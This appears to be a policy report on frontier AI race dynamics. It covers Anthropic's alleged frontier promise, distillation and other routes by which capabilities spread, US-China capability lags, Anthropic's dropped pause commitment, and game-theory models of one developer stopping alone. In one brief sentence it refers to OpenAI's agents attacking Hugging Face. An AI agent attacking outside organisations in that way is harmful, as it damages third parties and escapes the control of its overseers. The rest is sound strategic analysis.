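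On Williams's view, pushing the frontier and declining to push it differ morally even if the outcome is the same. A developer whose own system causes a catastrophe has done the harm, while one that stopped and could not prevent a rival's catastrophe has at most allowed it. This distinction does not help a company that only keeps pace with its rivals, since it is still building the dangerous technology.

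The distinction is a good reason for an individual to turn down a job. It is less convincing as a guide for a company that says it exists to make AI safer, because the victims of a catastrophe would be no better off if the company had played no part in causing it. Amodei argues that when many developers are able to build AI, how they build it matters enormously, as well as whether they do. George could make a similar case for taking the job and working slowly. Whether this argument succeeds depends on how much safer the careful developer is than the one that would replace it.

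### Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

In a 2023 statement, Anthropic came close to describing a policy of keeping level with the frontier. The company said that it generally did not publish capability research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It explained that it had begun to release Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public systems was smaller. It also warned that too much caution would leave safety-minded researchers working far behind the frontier. Anthropic made no promise about future releases, and one reader noted that a "smaller" gap suggested Claude was still slightly ahead. The same reader said an Anthropic employee had told them that the company wanted to be near the front but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race.

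Others got a firmer impression. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about a later model, reports that Amodei led Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, to believe the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen talked to Amodei in October 2022 and understood the policy in much the same way. As he understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for somebody else to raise the standard before catching up.

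In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as the most intelligent model on the market. Critics accused the company of breaking its word. Some defenders replied that Opus was only slightly better than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, so Anthropic was still roughly keeping level. The critics answered that Anthropic couldn't reassure worried supporters this way while telling customers that it led the field.

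Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, commented on *Anthropic AI made the right call*. He agreed that colleagues used to talk about being careful over when to release models, but said it had always been clear to him that these were "not commitments, just general thoughts about strategy". He had talked regularly to senior staff before joining the company and had never heard any of them make such a promise. He thought the belief that they had made one came from an honest miscommunication that became exaggerated as people repeated it. One critic offered to bet against this explanation, and another said that a different employee had described the idea as widespread inside the company in 2022. Hubinger had seen that employee's words and thought the critic had misdescribed them.

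The evidence supports something between the two accounts. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, though critical of Anthropic, accepts that this was never a hard public commitment. But Moskovitz and Branwen understood Amodei in much the same way, and both got their impressions from him, so the similarity is hard to attribute to rumour. Outsiders can't tell whether he described an intention that they took for a promise, or changed his mind after ChatGPT made the market far more competitive. Anthropic could have cleared this up in 2024 by stating its policy, and *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* criticises it for not doing so.

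In a forum poll, most respondents did not think that releasing Claude 3 had increased the risk from AI, and they may well have been right. But if Amodei did make a promise, and people invested money or took jobs because of it, Anthropic owed it to them to keep the promise or tell them that it had changed. That obligation would not depend on how the release affected the rest of the field, or on whether someone else would have done the same thing anyway.

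The alleged promise also seems to have left open whether "the frontier" meant the best model on sale or the best one in any laboratory, how large an advance counted as meaningful, and who would decide. Opus was a small step beyond GPT-4 and may have been no better than the models OpenAI had not yet released, although Anthropic advertised it as the new leader.

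## How one developer's advances reach the others

A company can study a rival's model much more closely once the model is on sale. It can also read the rival's papers, hire its staff, or notice that something it had thought impractical now works. This spread of advances, or diffusion, allows fast-following, in which a company stays close behind a leader by using what the leader has already shown to work. If the leader stops, rivals that depend on its advances have fewer to copy.

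### Ideas, staff and suppliers

Every rival can read a research paper or blog post the day it appears, but building a better model from it takes longer. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that even a company that understood a new method at once would still have to train a new model with it. If training took three months, the leader would make further progress in that time.

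Usually a rival also has to work out the method, because leading companies publish few details. In late 2020, DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, but described the design only in outline. Within seven months a small academic team had built a system that scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90%.

Companies copied OpenAI's o1 faster. It was the first "reasoning model", trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Several developers released their own within months, some using several times less computing power. According to a rumour reported in the essay, Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before the announcement, so the real lag would be longer even if the rumour is true.

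Part of what the other developers learned from OpenAI was that reasoning models work. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one company has made a breakthrough, others know that they can too, and they put far more effort into it.

Staff who change jobs can bring unpublished details, such as which experiments failed. They can share these in their first week, although the new employer still has to train a model. Epoch AI notes that researchers move from richer companies to poorer ones, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but many move in the other direction. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

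Companies also share suppliers. Leading developers pay a premium for the newest training data and reinforcement-learning environments, and the sellers often offer the same material to others months later for much less, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* describes the same cycle and concludes that a company can be months behind without being worse at research.

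Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas could make up for having only a tenth of the leaders' computing power. The leaders can also read the followers' papers, and some methods save more computation in larger models. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. They would have little need for so much experimentation if they could copy complete training methods.

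### Training on a rival's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, as Toner (2026) explained to the US Senate's judiciary committee. A developer that is behind opens accounts with a leading developer's service, sends it large numbers of tasks, and records the answers and any visible reasoning. It then trains its own model to respond the same way, and that model improves at the kinds of task the developer chose to send.

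Distillation takes little data. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones using about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens (fragments of words). Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Toner cites Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

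These counts come from Anthropic, which has a stake in the matter because it competes with the companies it accuses and argues that democracies should build the most capable systems. Moonshot attributes its Kimi K3 model's improvement to changes in architecture and denies that distillation was responsible, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

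DeepSeek tested distillation by training smaller models on the answers of its R1 model. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A somewhat smaller model trained on its answers scored 94.3% and 62.1%. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on the science questions. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can give a follower broadly similar abilities for several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. The follower still needs to do its own reinforcement learning.

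Other developers can start distilling the leader's model as soon as it is released, and they use distillation in the later, cheaper stages of training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would therefore affect Chinese companies' interim releases first, while a shortage of computing power would affect the pretraining of their next flagship models more.

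Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are collecting answers to train other models. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early estimate is that these measures have cut the data collected by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But trailing developers can still buy access through resellers, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In programming, trailing developers can also see which files the model edits and which tests it runs, and check the results by running the code.

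There are signs that the defences still work. Z.ai missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, and The Business Times reported that the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation. That explanation comes from one anonymous source, but it is consistent with the companies' figures.

### Open weights and stolen weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives others the finished system at once. Anyone with enough chips can run it, train it further or remove its safeguards. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private, so published weights mostly spread the advances of trailing developers, including to the leaders.

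One company's decision to release its models openly can lead others to do the same. Baidu gave up its policy of closed models in 2025 and cited DeepSeek's success as a reason. But other companies have become less open. By April 2026 Alibaba was keeping its best models closed, and Meta was becoming less keen to publish weights, according to Epoch AI.

Theft can transfer a model just as quickly, even one that is not on sale. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, warns that the American lead is illusory if another state can take most of it overnight by stealing weights or research secrets. He argues, citing a 2024 RAND Corporation report, that frontier developers are not on course to secure themselves against a state.

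Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it for many users, and the weights alone do not show how to build its successor. Stolen research secrets would be more useful for that. Holding back a release prevents distillation but not theft, so a developer that keeps its best model private also needs to guard it well. Parrack counts time to improve security among the benefits of slowing down.

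### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to estimate how long ago the frontier was at a follower's current score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes a similar comparison for skill at cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes another cyber estimate, from October 2026.

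| Followers | Skill tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Open models since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | General | 4 on average |
| GLM-5.3, the best open model on this test (Epoch AI) | Cyber | 6–7 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open (AISI) | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Chinese models (Epoch AI) | General | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |

These figures show no clear trend. Epoch AI had earlier put the general lag of open models at three months, so by that measure they have fallen slightly further behind. AISI found that their lag in cyber skills has shrunk from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

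These estimates may also understate the lags. Epoch AI dates models by public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead. The measured lag of open models has also been nearly twice as long on unpublished test questions as on public tests.

These lags all measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, the time a follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Anyone considering a pause needs to know the forward-looking gap, but it is harder to estimate because the follower's future speed depends on its chips, its staff and how much it can still learn from the leader.

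### What an American slowdown would do to Chinese AI

ChinaTalk tried to estimate how much Chinese developers would lose if American companies slowed down. It calls the benefit they get from following a leader "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding close behind another rider. The term covers every such benefit, including distillation, cheaper data and stolen secrets.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think-tank, estimates that leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese companies, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with computing power in the past, IFP thinks this should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, it estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. This leaves a lead of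 about 6.5 months, close to the seven months that Epoch AI observed.

ChinaTalk concludes that China is about 6–7 months behind and would be 13–14 months behind without fast-following. It says fast-following is probably worth slightly more than IFP's figure because distillation is only part of it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the gain from distillation to having four times as many chips. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months, so four times as many chips would make up about 6.5 months.

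The weak point is the figure of 16. Parrack puts the national advantage at nine to one, but a leading American company's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to one. On IFP's scale, a 3.5-to-one advantage is worth about six months, which would account for nearly the whole observed gap, leaving little for distillation to explain. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a fivefold advantage to produce a lead of only three to six months, because both countries divide their chips among many companies. But Epoch AI found that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The estimate of 13–14 months without fast-following therefore seems more plausible for the start-ups than for giants like Alibaba, which have more chips of their own.

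Chinese researchers might also keep up by finding more efficient methods. ChinaTalk doubts this because companies with more computing power can run more experiments. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, also sees no strong evidence that China has an advantage in efficiency. He estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years. This is longer than IFP's estimate, which shows how uncertain it is to convert computing power into time.

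ChinaTalk then considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, the United States limits what its companies can use to develop AI, for example by capping their computing power or restricting the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the Americans would then lose a good part of their lead, but probably not all of it.

By a rough estimate using IFP's scale, if American companies gave up half the computing power they use for development, their lead would fall from about 6.5 months to 3.25. If they gave up three-quarters, it would disappear. These figures assume that drafting always wins back 6.5 months. If it instead wins back half of whatever advantage the leader's computing power provides, the lead would be nearly five months after the first cut and still over three after the second. The second assumption seems more realistic, because a follower that is close behind has less to copy.

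In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies keep developing AI at full speed but spend longer testing new models before releasing them. If drafting is worth six months and the companies wait an extra six, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the true gap between American and Chinese AI to stay about the same or widen, although China's best models might look closer to the American models on sale. The American companies would lose some revenue, but not necessarily to Chinese rivals. The government could also combine this delay with limits on development.

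ChinaTalk infers that the United States could regulate AI without first reaching an agreement with China. It acknowledges that nobody knows what form a slowdown would take and that there are counterarguments, including that delaying releases has little effect on ideas that spread through gossip, staff moves or espionage.

The starting figures may also be out of date. They describe a period when Chinese companies could distil American models fairly freely and rent American chips abroad. According to IFP figures reported in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, remote access supplied nearly a quarter of China's computing power for AI and smuggled chips another fifth. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag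 could grow to nine months as both routes narrow. A longer lag would make an American slowdown safer in the short run. It would also mean that Chinese developers were gaining less from American advances, so a slowdown would deprive them of less.

### A leader and a follower

A simple model, built for this report with invented numbers, illustrates why a follower may react differently when a leader speeds up, slows down or stops.

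Suppose the leader gains *c* points of capability a month. The follower gains *g* points from its own work, plus *k* points for every point by which it trails the leader, so its speed is

*g* + *k* × gap.

A larger gap gives the follower more to copy, so the follower speeds up as it falls behind. The gap stops changing when both developers move at the same speed, which happens when the gap equals (*c* − *g*)/*k*. With *c* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.1, the gap settles at 5 points, or five months of the leader's progress. The table starts with this gap.

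| Leader's new speed | What happens to the gap | Speed of the frontier in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Widens towards 7 | 1.2 |
| 1 | Stays at 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Shrinks towards zero, but the leader stays ahead | 0.5 |
| 0 | Closes in about 7 months, and the follower takes the lead | 0.5 |

When the leader speeds up by 0.2 points a month, the follower eventually speeds up by the same amount, with a little under two-thirds of that change happening in the first ten months. When the leader slows down, the follower eventually slows by the same amount, but never below the 0.5 points a month it can manage alone. If the leader slows below that speed, it gives up its lead without slowing the follower any further.

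Stopping holds the frontier still for about seven months, while slowing to 0.5 would not. Safety researchers might find those months valuable. After that, the frontier moves at the same speed in both cases, but only the leader that slowed is still in front. The follower needs seven months to cover a gap that the leader crossed in five, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer.

A pause by the leader slows the frontier less when a rival is close behind. Suppose *g* is 0.95, so the gap settles at only half a point. If the leader stops, it loses its lead in about two weeks. The frontier then moves at 0.95, almost as fast as before, because the rival relied little on the leader's advances.

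The model can also represent ChinaTalk's release delay. In this version of the distant-follower example, the leader keeps working at full speed but starts holding each model back for six months. If the follower can learn only from released models, the gap between the best models on sale shrinks from 5 points to about 0.5 by the end of the first six months, then slowly returns to 5. The true gap, which counts the leader's private models, eventually grows to 11. If half of what the follower learns comes from leaks that the delay does not affect, the true gap grows to only 8. In both cases the delay preserves the lead, as ChinaTalk concluded, although the public would at first see the follower nearly catch up.

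The largest simplification is that *g* and *k* stay fixed. New limits on chips would lower *g*, and better defences against distillation would lower *k*. A follower that has relied on copying might also put more staff on original research once there is less to copy, which would raise *g*.

### Catching up with a tenth of the computing power

If the leader stops, a follower with very few chips can also catch up by waiting for training methods to become more efficient. This limits what governments can achieve by controlling the chip supply, which Carlsmith considers an important source of leverage. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

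A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power needs a tenfold gain in efficiency, or about 3.3 halvings. At eight months each, that takes 27 months. Across the plausible range of halving times, it takes about 17 to 47 months.

Progress may be faster now, since METR found that AI had roughly doubled the pace of improvement at Anthropic. If the halving time is now four months, the same calculation gives 13 months. METR studied only one company and did not measure efficiency alone, so this figure is more a warning that the time could be that short than a forecast.

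These waits are longer than IFP's scale might suggest because this calculation assumes a fixed target and improvement only in methods. IFP compares a follower with a leader whose chips and methods are both improving. If the leader quadruples its computing power each year while methods improve at the 2024 rate, a sixteenfold advantage equals about 14 months of the leader's progress, close to IFP's 13. A follower with a sixteenth of the chips would need 32 months to match a stopped leader through more efficient methods alone, or less if it could also buy chips.

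Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause. Epoch AI points out that companies with a lot of computing power developed many of the most important methods, including reasoning models, and that testing a method at large scale takes a lot of computation. If those companies stopped capability research, the followers would have to do much more of this work themselves.

We can estimate from Parrack's figures how much slower that could be. He thinks a 3.5-fold advantage in computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast, so speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. By that rule, a developer with a tenth of the computing power works at a little under a third of the leader's speed. If the leader could halve the computing requirement every eight months, this developer working alone would take about 25 months per halving and about seven years to catch up.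 In practice, it would have help from universities and any companies that had not stopped. It could also spend the first months of a pause trying methods the leader had already published.

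## What happens when one careful developer stops

If the leading developer stops for long enough, another will have the most capable AI. Many people at the leading companies think stopping alone is dangerous as well as costly, because the new leader may be less careful. This is the displacement argument, and Anthropic wrote it into company policy in February 2026.

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic considers what would happen if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without strong ones. It expects that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that responsible developers would "lose their ability to do safety research". The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough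 to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and, for each one, the safety and security measures that would keep the risk acceptable. If the measures for the next level were not ready before its models reached it, Anthropic would stop developing and releasing models until the measures were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

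Anthropic's promise to pause always had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the clause through the policy's versions. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader, letting Anthropic lower its standards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, though Anthropic would also press the US government to act. Many people still thought the pause was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

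Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. But it turned several stronger measures, including security good enough to stop a state from stealing its models, into recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow them alone. It also made a few commitments that depend on what its competitors do, and began publishing safety goals and regular risk reports on its models.

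Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had been pushing for the change for about a year. He thinks the old policy worked well when it set a difficult but achievable target. For instance, it got many parts of the company to cooperate on stopping users from tricking its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. The next levels seemed to require defences against the most powerful states, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the defences ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the business so severely that it amounted to a pause.

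The promise also gave Anthropic's staff a reason not to find danger, because the company might have to stop if they decided that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They thought Anthropic probably would not have paused anyway, and that admitting this was better than keeping a promise it would not honour. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return.

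Unrealistic standards and distorted tests are good reasons to rewrite a policy, but Anthropic could have dealt with both and kept some promise to pause by setting more achievable standards and letting outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold. But the claim about competitors counts against stopping alone even if the standards are sensible and the tests are accurate.

### When stopping lowers the risk

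The displacement argument depends on four claims:

- The developer that stops is safer than those that would replace it.
- Its rivals would not slow down too.
- Being at the frontier gives it influence over safety that it would lose by leaving.
- It adds less danger by continuing than it averts.

Carlsmith's example of two countries racing to build superintelligence helps show how much each claim matters. Carlsmith supposes the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

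If your rival is going to rush, it's better for you to rush too, since a 50% risk is better than a 60% risk. This agrees with the displacement argument. But if your rival is going to hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so it's probably better to hold back as well. Each player may therefore do best to copy the other, which makes the game a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. It is stable for both players to rush or for both to hold back, and they only need to coordinate on the better outcome.

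You may have to decide before you know what your rival will do. Let *q* be the chance that your rival stops if you do. Counting only extinction, the risk if you stop is

10% × *q* + 60% × (1 − *q*) = 60% − 50% × *q*.

This is below 50% when *q* is above 20%. Stopping unilaterally can therefore be safer even if your rival will probably carry on, because you gain so much if it stops too.

The 20% figure assumes that you would certainly win if you raced. If you had only an even chance of winning, the risk from racing would be 55%, and you would need only a 10% chance that your rival would follow. The result also depends on the three risks. The table again assumes that you would win the race.

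| Risk if you are first | Risk if your rival is first | Risk if both go slowly | Chance of following needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| 58% | 60% | 10% | 4% |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |

A developer that is only slightly safer than its rival should be much more willing to stop than one that is far safer. Stopping is also less attractive if going slowly doesn't reduce the risk much, perhaps because researchers have no good way to use the time.

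A company usually has several rivals. Suppose it has three, each deciding independently, and the risk returns to 60% if even one carries on. Stopping would then break even if each rival had about a 58% chance of following. Their decisions would probably not be independent, though, because a new law or a frightening accident could lead all three to stop at once. That would bring the chance needed from each rival back towards 20%.

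People also care about who wins. Suppose you think a surviving world led by your rival would be half as good as one led by you, and a world in which both went slowly would be halfway between. The chance you need then rises from 20% to about 63%. If a world led by your rival would be less than a ninth as good as yours, you should rush even if your rival has stopped. If your rival feels the same way about you, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Some people may see a race between democracies and dictatorships this way. Such a low value is much harder to justify for a victory by another American company under the same laws, so the 20% figure is a better guide between those companies.

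### Whether the careful developer is really safer

In its policy, Anthropic assumes it is one of the responsible developers. There is some evidence for this. According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier company explains in such a structured way why it goes ahead with its models despite the risks. But a company can describe its risks well and still take them, and Anthropic largely sets its own safety goals and judges its own progress.

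A more general objection is that every developer can believe it is the careful one. Suppose two companies each put the risk at 50% if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if the other does. They can't both be right, but each has a reason to race. If the risk is really 55% whoever wins, neither makes anyone safer by winning, and stopping would lower the risk if there were any chance that the other would follow. Grace notes that many people who worried about AI safety went on to work on AI capabilities, and some of them now run AI companies. Their worry may be sincere, but each can still use it as a reason to stay ahead of the others.

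Some developers probably are much more careful than others. But a developer's own opinion is weak evidence that it is one of the careful ones, especially when its staff would lose a great deal of money by stopping. If it cut its estimate of its advantage from ten percentage points to five, a 10% chance that its rival would follow would be enough to justify stopping. It would do better still to get the estimate from someone with nothing to gain from the answer.

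Grace also points out that winning is futile for the more safety-minded team if it can't make its AI safe enough to avoid disaster. Careful developers can still guard their models better and watch them more closely, which should reduce some risks. But if those precautions stop working on much more capable systems, careful developers lose most of their advantage at the stage where the displacement argument most depends on it.

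### Whether rivals would follow

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. If each company would slow down provided the other did, they are in a stag hunt, and neither wants to go first. Karnofsky, however, doesn't regard the race as a coordination problem. He thinks some companies close behind the frontier would see a pause as an opportunity.

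How rivals behave depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. In the game from Grace's 2022 essay, a 50% chance of disaster if anybody builds makes it best to copy the other player. If we vary that chance and keep her other numbers, the best move changes twice:

| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Best move |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever the other player does |
| 45–90% | Copy the other player |
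| Above 90% | Don't build, whatever the other player does |

Grace invented the payoffs, so the exact boundaries mean little. But a rival that puts the risk at 5% will behave as if it were in an ordinary arms race, while one that puts it at 60% may be glad of a chance to stop. If a pause leads the first rival to raise its estimate of the risk, it might stop too.

Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible sign of serious danger and could have pushed others to act. A company that gives up revenue is more convincing than one that publishes a worrying report and releases the model anyway.

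Karnofsky expected the opposite in the political climate of early 2026. He describes a wide grey zone in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't persuade others that it is high. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic introduced stricter protections because it could not rule out that its models would help people make chemical or biological weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thought that stopping on such evidence would have made the company look deluded and would probably have made it easier for rivals to hire staff and raise money. He also thinks people listen more to a proposal to stop the race if it comes from somebody who might win.

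He accepts that stopping alone could become the right choice, but doesn't think anyone can specify the circumstances well enough to promise it. His argument, which he made before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, is strongest when only the company can see the danger. A developer that stopped after a public incident like that would be less likely to seem alarmist, and its rivals would have more trouble explaining why they had carried on.

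Rivals also respond to what they expect each other to do. Carlsmith warns that predictions of defection can be self-fulfilling, since a player who is sure the other will rush has a reason to rush first. When a leading company announces that it can't promise to stop alone, it may be describing its situation honestly, but it also gives rivals less reason to hope it will stop first. Many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's, so the effect could be large.

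A rival might slow down even if it doesn't want to, because it would have fewer of the leader's advances to copy. That would make the risk after a pause somewhat lower than Carlsmith's example suggests, at least while the rival was catching up.

### What a developer could still do after leaving the race

Anthropic has influenced its competitors. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own, and those frameworks later helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky adds that governments find it much easier to require something that companies already do.

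But Anthropic published its framework six months before it first claimed to have the most intelligent model on the market, which supports Mowshowitz's point that a company can have this influence without leading. A company with no up-to-date models would probably have found it harder to show that the framework was practical.

A developer that stopped capability research could keep its safety teams working for as long as it could pay them, so the claim that it would lose its ability to do safety research is too strong. The results those teams published might also make its rivals' systems safer.

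Grace built a spreadsheet model in which this is enough to make leaving the race worthwhile. You and a rival each divide your effort between capability and safety, and half of each developer's safety work also benefits the other. Your rival puts everything into capability. You have an even chance of building advanced AI first if you do the same, and no chance if you put everything into safety. Grace also assumes that your rival is somewhat more likely than you to use powerful AI badly.

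In her example, an unsafe system has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Your best choice is still to put all your effort into safety, because your work takes your rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more than a 50% chance of winning with an unsafe system of your own.

We can add the same effect to Carlsmith's example. Suppose the careful developer leaves and does extra safety research. If that research cuts its rival's risk by more than a sixth, from 60% to below 50%, leaving lowers the risk of extinction even if the rival never slows down. If it cuts the rival's risk by only a tenth, to 54%, leaving still lowers the risk of extinction as long as the rival has more than about a 9% chance of following.

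A sixth would be hard to achieve, however, because the calculation counts only research that the developer would not have published if it had kept racing, and Anthropic already publishes safety research. The developer's rival would also have to use the new results, and one objection Grace reports from her friends is that it might not. A developer would need to offer methods that were easy to adopt and didn't make products worse.

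### How much danger each competitor adds

Under version 3.0, Anthropic may justify going ahead with a dangerous model partly by arguing that others already pose much of the danger. It must then compare its models and safety measures with those of its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic must get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

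Several companies can make this argument at once. Suppose five developers each have an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 18.5%. Each can correctly say that the risk would still be about 15% if it alone stopped, even though the five together create all of the risk. Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic's old escape clause would have given it a reason to claim that it added little risk even when it added a lot. The new rule creates the same temptation, although the company now has to set out its reasoning.

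A second developer can also add danger even if it is the safer of the two. Carlsmith mentions that when both sides rush, their attempts to align their AIs may fail independently. In his example, the safer developer has a 50% chance of succeeding and its rival has a 40% chance. If both build superintelligence and the failures are completely independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (50% × 40%), or 80%. If the safer developer stays out, the chance of failure is 60%, so holding back is then the better choice even if the rival rushes. This applies only if the first superintelligence doesn't prevent anyone from building the second.

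Competition may also make every developer less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, chosen at random between 0 and *µ*, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

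A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also adds a risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

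*s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*).

If this exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. A high *µ* makes the race safer because skill then matters more than skimping on safety.

Teams that know only their own capability take more risks when they are weak. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead over the second team allows. With a lead of *Δ*, its safety is *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when *µ* = 2:

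| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own, a result that surprised the model's inventors. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, a larger field can be slightly safer because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, for example, the risk falls from about 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

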